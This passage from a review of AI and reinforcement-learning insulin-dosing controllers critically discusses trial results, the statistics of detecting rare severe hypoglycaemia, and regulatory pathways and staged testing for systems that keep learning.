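| Mean finger-stick glucose | 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) | 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 37.5% | 13.6% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which the protocol defined as glucose below 40 mg/dL or an episode that required another person's help. High glucose decreased substantially, and time below range did not increase.

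It is much less clear that RL-DITR caused the improvement. The trial had no control group, and people admitted to hospital to improve their glucose control usually do improve. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues used published studies and the hospital's earlier patients to estimate that clinicians' adjustments would lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from 11 mmol/L. Mean glucose in the trial also fell by 2.5 mmol/L. This result is consistent with RL-DITR doing as well as clinicians, but is not evidence that it did better. The doctors rated the program as time-saving, which may be its more realistic benefit on a busy ward.

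The doctors' power to reject doses also limits what the trial can show about the policy alone. They adopted 90.2% of the policy's recommendations. If the policy proposes 100 doses, two of them dangerous, and the doctors reject ten including those two, the trial records no harm, even though an unsupervised patient would have received both dangerous doses. A list of the rejected doses, with an estimate of what each would have done, would be more informative about unsupervised use than the glucose results.

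### Learning from high-fat meals and exercise

*Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at McGill University in Montreal of a program that kept learning from each participant. High-fat meals usually need more insulin than the carbohydrate count suggests, and meals followed by aerobic exercise need less, but the size of the adjustment varies between people. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes who inject their insulin took part for 16 weeks.

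The program ran with a phone app, which, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Learning Algorithm for MDI Individuals With Type 1 Diabetes*, collected insulin doses, carbohydrate and fat content, the glucose level and trend at the meal, and the type and timing of any exercise afterwards. Participants injected themselves, so they could reject a recommended dose, but patients who trust an app may reject its recommendations less often than a physician would.

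The researchers compared glucose after meals at the start of the study and after the program had learned. Their main glucose measure was incremental area, which adds up, minute by minute, how far glucose is above or below its premeal level.

| Situation | Measure | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-fat meals | Incremental area (mmol/L × min) | 378 | 38 |
| High-fat meals | Time below 70 mg/dL | 5.3% | 1.8% |
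| Meals before exercise | Incremental area (mmol/L × min) | −395 | 132 |
| Meals before exercise | Time below 70 mg/dL | 5.3% | 1.4% |

Over five hours, an area of 378 equals an average rise of 23 mg/dL, and an area of −395 equals an average fall of 24 mg/dL. After learning, the averages would be rises of 2 and 8 mg/dL. Time below 70 mg/dL fell after both kinds of meal, which is encouraging because a program that had only learned to give more insulin with fat would probably have caused more lows.

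This trial also lacked a control group. Participants recorded their meals and exercise for four months, and many people would get better at dosing over that time without an algorithm. Jafar and colleagues describe the study as a feasibility test and say randomised trials are warranted.

### What a control group adds

The same Montreal group has since run such a trial with a different learning method. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 84 adults with type 1 diabetes who were randomised to one of two phone apps for 12 weeks. All of them wore a glucose sensor. Each week, one app used a Bayesian optimisation algorithm to analyse the previous seven days of sensor data and recommend new basal and mealtime doses. The control group had the same app with an ordinary bolus calculator that did not learn.

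HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose, fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the algorithm and from 8.6% to 8.5% without it. After adjustment for starting values, the difference was 0.40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75). The average fall was 0.55 points in the algorithm group and 0.14 in the control group. Without a control group, the algorithm would have appeared to cause the whole 0.55-point fall, although about a quarter of it would probably have happened anyway.

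However, the sensor data showed no difference between the groups in time in range, below range or above range. By the usual conversion, 0.4 points of HbA1c corresponds to about 11 mg/dL of average glucose, so some difference should have been visible. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the trial was too small to detect it because glucose varies so much in people who inject insulin, and that their early sensors were less accurate than newer ones. Both explanations are reasonable, but the confidence interval for the HbA1c difference almost reaches zero, so a second trial would be worthwhile. Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) concerns exploratory results, not this main comparison.

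The trial is also a good model for supervising a system that continues to learn. The algorithm made 504 weekly recommendations, and participants overrode 41 of them. A clinician had to approve any setting that had moved more than 30% from its starting value or from the last approved change. Clinicians reviewed 50 such changes and approved them all without modification. Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. The algorithm group had 22 adverse events and the other group had four, but 12 of the 22 were respiratory infections, including COVID-19, which insulin advice is unlikely to cause.

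Three earlier randomised trials of other dose advisers, with 80, 37 and 54 participants, found no improvement in glucose control. A promising feasibility study is therefore a poor predictor of a controlled trial's results.

A trial in type 2 diabetes also shows why large improvements need to be compared with a control group. Close Concerns' *ATTD (Advanced Technologies and Treatments in Diabetes) 2026* (2026), a report from a diabetes technology conference, describes how researchers briefly used an automated pump to find the right basal dose for adults who normally injected it. Time in range rose by about 20 percentage points to 67%, but a control group whose doses followed CGM readings achieved similar improvements once everyone was back on injections. RL-DITR's gain of 24 points could likewise be due to ordinary dose adjustment. A control group is also practical on a ward. ADA Meeting News'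 *Automated insulin delivery demonstrates efficacy in glycemic management in the hospital* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which automated delivery improved inpatients' glucose outcomes compared with injections and a CGM.

### A learned module inside a pump system

RL-DITR and the McGill program only gave advice. Researchers at the University of Virginia are testing a reinforcement-learning component that helps control a pump. Their existing system, AIDANET, combines a phone app, a CGM and a pump, and can dose without meal announcements. The new component, the Bolus Priming System (BPS_RL), is meant to improve glucose control mainly at meals and overnight, according to the university's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025). The FDA permitted the trial partly on the basis of computer simulations.

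Sixteen adults with type 1 diabetes were to take part for about three weeks. They would first use AIDANET at home for a week. They would then spend three days and two nights in a hotel, using AIDANET for 18 hours with the new component and 18 hours without it, in random order. After that, they would use AIDANET with the new component at home for a week while staff monitored them remotely. Because everyone would use both systems, differences between people would largely cancel out of the comparison. But 18 hours includes only a few meals, so one unusually large dinner could noticeably affect a participant's result.

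The protocol limits risk in several ways. The University of Virginia (2024) consent form for a related AIDANET trial describes staff, including nurses, staying with participants at the hotel around the clock. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists further conditions for the BPS_RL trial. Participants need a companion who knows the emergency procedures and either lives with them or can reach them within about 30 minutes. People who had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the past year cannot take part. These precautions are sensible, but the exclusion means a good result would not apply to the people at greatest risk of severe lows.

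The registry entry describes the module as "Reinforcement Learning trained", which suggests that its training ended before the trial, and mentions no further learning from participants. The entry lists no results. Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, a copy of the registry entry last updated in May 2025, gives a completion date of July 2025, but the 2026 copy still lists the trial as enrolling.

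At the March 2026 conference, Marc Breton of the University of Virginia discussed early trial results for an AI-driven version of AIDANET. It is unclear whether they came from the same trial. UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* describes a study of about nine weeks, mostly at home, that would give much more information about everyday use.

AIDANET without the new component also uses a neural network, but one that copies the system's earlier algorithm rather than one trained to discover better doses. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a week-long pilot trial in six adults, in which this small network reproduced the earlier algorithm's doses almost exactly. Without meal announcements, the participants' time in range averaged 67.7%. Over the whole week, they spent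 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 0.9% during a week of usual care. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a similar comparison in which a neural network achieved 86.1% time in range and the MPC algorithm 87.5%, but the network needed only a sixth of the computation. The word "AI" in a trial's title can therefore refer to a fast copy of a familiar controller, whose safety is much easier to argue for than that of a newly learned policy.

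### A frozen policy in pigs

DPARC is a complete controller learned in simulation. *Zero-shot automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes* (2026), a preprint, calls it "zero-shot" because a new user does not have to enter personal settings, announce carbohydrates or wait for the program to train on their data. The policy is frozen, but its doses can still adapt because its neural network infers the user's current physiology from the last 24 hours of glucose readings and insulin doses.

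Suppose 2 units of insulin at breakfast lower glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of the expected 40. That response is part of the network's input at lunch, so the network can give less insulin without retraining. This partly answers the earlier objection that a frozen policy repeats its mistakes. However, the input covers only the past day, so the network can't use what happened one Saturday to adjust doses the next Saturday.

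DPARC can start after one hour of data, with neutral values filling in the missing 23 hours. In simulations with random, unannounced meals, it adapted within an hour and came close to a model personalised to each patient. One hour is very short, because even a dose given at the start may not have reached its peak effect by then. The controller's first few hours on a new user need especially close supervision.

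In supervised pig studies with unannounced meals, DPARC maintained high time in range without manual configuration. Animal trials are a useful check because a policy that depends on a simulator's errors should perform worse in a real body. Pig studies can't test how the controller would perform when a person forgets a sensor, spends a night drinking or takes an extra dose by hand. High time in range also doesn't rule out dangerous lows. The researchers describe DPARC as a preclinical proof of concept that needs prospective testing in people.

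### Full automation in commercial systems

Companies are already moving towards fully automated insulin delivery without reinforcement learning. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that detect unannounced meals or compensate for them. The typical algorithm detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were correct. Detection took 25 to 40 minutes.

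For someone who eats three times a day, those figures mean about 2.6 correct detections a day and one false alarm every five days. If a false alarm triggered a dose of 3 units, at a correction factor (CF) of 20 mg/dL per unit, it would lower glucose by 60 mg/dL with no food to offset the drop. A cautious system therefore gives a small dose at first, which leaves glucose higher after real meals. Ibrahim and colleagues found that time in range varied from 65% to 89% across studies, many of them simulated.

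Three companies are close to applying for clearance. MedTech Dive reports that Insulet tested several versions of a fully automated algorithm in 24 people with type 2 diabetes. With the final version and no mealtime boluses, time in range averaged 68%, and median time below range was 0.14%. There was no severe hypoglycaemia. Insulet plans to apply to the FDA in 2027 and launch in 2028. Tandem also aims to apply in 2027. MiniMed has begun the main trial of its Vivera algorithm. In a feasibility study of Vivera without user input, time in range was 73.8%.

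Academic groups are also running larger trials. *Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues, 2026) reports a multicentre randomised trial of full automation in people with type 1 diabetes. Insulin dosing may be harder to automate for exercise than for meals. Rayhan Lal of Stanford, who has type 1 diabetes and has gone without mealtime boluses for several years, told the 2026 conference that exercise remained the greatest challenge.

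No cleared product is known to use reinforcement learning to dose insulin. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* describes such methods as emerging research tools, not established parts of routine care. By the time a learned controller is ready for a large trial, competing systems may already dose without meal announcements, in which case removing carbohydrate counting would no longer be enough of an advantage.

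### How many patients it takes to rule out rare harm

Severe hypoglycaemia is uncommon on modern treatment. In *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, people using automated delivery had 1.82 severe events per 100 patient-years. A patient-year is one person treated for a year, or about 52 people each treated for a week.

If events occur independently at a rate of λ per patient-year, the chance of seeing none in n patient-years is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

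e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0/n

Sixteen people treated for one week provide 16 × 7/365 = 0.31 patient-years. If none of them has a severe event, the upper limit is 3.0/0.31, or about 10 severe events per person per year. The table shows the same calculation for several trials.

| Period of treatment | Patient-years | Upper limit if no severe events occur (per person per year) |
|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR: 16 people, 5 days | 0.22 | 14 |
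| Virginia's final home week: 16 people planned | 0.31 | 10 |
| McGill reinforcement-learning trial: 15 people, 16 weeks | 4.6 | 0.65 |
| Bayesian adviser: 42 people, 12 weeks | 9.7 | 0.31 |
| Control-IQ: 112 people, 6 months | 56 | 0.05 |

The Control-IQ row uses the size of a trial described in *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents*, which had 56 patient-years, about 250 times the RL-DITR total. A policy that caused one severe event per person per year, 55 times the commercial rate above, would still have an 80% chance of causing none in a trial the size of RL-DITR's.

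To show that the rate of severe events is below 0.1 per person per year, a developer needs 30 patient-years with none. That means 60 people for six months, or about 1,560 people for a week. But a controller as safe as the commercial one would have a 42% chance of at least one event in that time, and therefore of failing the trial. A trial that allows up to two events needs 63 patient-years, or 126 people for six months. The same controller would have an 89% chance of passing it.

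A limit of 0.1 is still more than five times the commercial rate of 0.018. To detect a doubling of that rate with 80% power, a trial would need about 1,300 patient-years in each of two groups. No trial of automated delivery comes near this size. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* reviewed 18 randomised trials with 52 to 172 participants each, most lasting three to six months. A larger trial of Control-IQ in type 2 diabetes, listed in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, followed 319 people for 13 weeks, which is only about 80 patient-years across both groups. A moderate increase in severe events can therefore be detected only after release, in thousands of users.

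The formula also assumes that everyone has the same risk. If 5% of people account for nearly all severe lows, a trial of 16 has a 44% chance of including none of those people. Treating the same 16 participants for longer would not help, so a trial needs many participants as well as many patient-years. Excluding people with recent severe lows makes the trial safer but leaves the risk in that group unknown.

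Small trials are better at measuring time below 54 mg/dL than at detecting rare episodes of severe hypoglycemia, because a continuous glucose monitor takes so many readings. If people using a controller spend 3% of their time below 54 mg/dL, three times the accepted limit, a one-week trial with 16 people will probably show it. That result is enough to stop development, although a good result does not rule out a rare severe episode.

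### What regulators ask for

The FDA regulates the algorithm that turns sensor readings into pump commands as a separate device, called an interoperable automated glycemic controller. The regulation (21 CFR 862.1356) requires clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic conditions. Results from the UVA/Padova simulator do not replace these data. The manufacturer must also show that users can operate the controller safely and that it communicates securely and reliably with the sensor and pump. If the FDA considers it necessary, the manufacturer must keep collecting data after release to look for rare adverse events.

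The regulation does not prescribe a control method, so a learned policy could qualify. A new controller usually reaches the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that the controller is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. For a neural network, the difficult part is likely to be showing that it behaves safely in situations the trial did not include, because engineers cannot read its rules as they can those of a PID controller.

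The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop systems in class III, the highest-risk class. An independent organisation called a notified body examines the design and clinical evidence, and must approve later changes that could affect safety or performance. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk AI systems on risk management, data quality and human oversight.

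### Approving a policy that changes

A frozen policy fits these rules more easily because the version sold is the same one tested in the trial. If 126 people use it for six months, the trial provides 63 patient-years of evidence about one policy. But if each person's copy keeps learning, there are soon 126 different policies with at most half a patient-year of evidence for each, and a user in the following year will have another policy that the trial didn't test.

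A developer can instead test the whole learning procedure, including the limits on what it may change, as the Bayesian adviser trial did. Every participant ended with different doses, and the result applies to the weekly algorithm together with its 30% review rule. This approach works if the procedure remains fixed and future users resemble the participants. It works less well for a neural network that can change any of its doses, because a few months of learning do not show how the network might set doses after five years.

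Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer can seek approval for specified future changes to AI software when it first submits the device. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Changes within the plan need no new submission, but significant changes outside it generally require one. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn are not a substantial modification if the provider planned them in advance and they were part of the first assessment.

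For an insulin policy, a useful plan would have to specify at least:

- **what may change:** for example, the network's internal numbers but not its maximum dose, its inputs or the age group it treats
- **which data count:** how many patients and days, how the developer handles missing meals and sensor gaps, and which patients remain outside training for the test
- **what the new version must pass:** simulated faults, an upper limit on time below 54 mg/dL and a statistical test against the original approved version
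- **how many attempts are allowed:** the number of versions that the developer may put through the test
- **how release works:** who receives the update first, how long the developer waits, what triggers a return to the old version and how users learn that their dosing has changed

The developer also needs to calculate how reliably the trigger for returning to the old version would detect harm. Suppose 500 people use an update for four weeks, or 38 patient-years, and the developer withdraws it after four severe events. If the update leaves the rate of severe events at 0.018 per person per year, the chance of an unnecessary withdrawal is 0.6%. If it raises the rate to 0.2, the chance of withdrawal is 95%, but if it only doubles the rate, the chance is 5%. The plan should therefore also monitor a more frequent event, such as readings below 54 mg/dL, which would reveal a smaller deterioration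 within days.

### From simulation to monitored use

No single test can detect every failure, so developers can increase a controller's authority in steps. The table shows one way to do this, with each stage exposing patients to slightly more risk than the last.

| Stage | Who controls the dose | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on virtual patients kept out of training | The policy, with no real patient | Overdoses after missed meals or sensor faults, and a policy that fits only its training patients |
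| Analysis of past records | The original clinicians or devices | Recommended doses with few similar cases, and estimated lows above the limit |
| Animal study | The policy, with researchers able to stop it | Dependence on simulator errors in insulin absorption or sensor delay |
| Silent running during normal care | The usual clinician or device | Missing inputs and implausible recommendations |
| Advice that a clinician confirms | The clinician | Frequent rejections, and lows from doses that looked reasonable |
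| Automated dosing in a hotel or hospital | The policy, with staff present | Frequent lows, repeated overdosing at meals, and swings between high and low |
| Home use with remote monitoring | The policy, with the user and staff able to intervene | Problems with exercise, blocked tubes and alarms that fail to wake people |
| Randomised trial lasting months | The policy, with the user able to intervene | No benefit over existing treatment, or a severe-event rate well above that treatment's |
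| Monitored release | The policy, with the user able to intervene | Rare events, harm in groups that the trials excluded, and gradual changes in performance |

Some systems can skip a stage. A program that only advises hospital doctors does not need a pig study, and a home controller may have to skip the advisory stage if no clinician is available to confirm doses every five minutes. For an automated controller, the riskiest step is probably the move from advice to automated dosing, because nobody stops bad doses before they are given. Developers can prepare for it by examining every dose that clinicians rejected during the advisory stage.

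Each stage also needs a limit set in advance, such as less than 1% of time below 54 mg/dL, and a plan for what happens if the controller exceeds it. If the developers retrain the policy in response, they should repeat the earlier tests, starting with the simulated faults, because retraining can fix the failure they found and introduce a new one.
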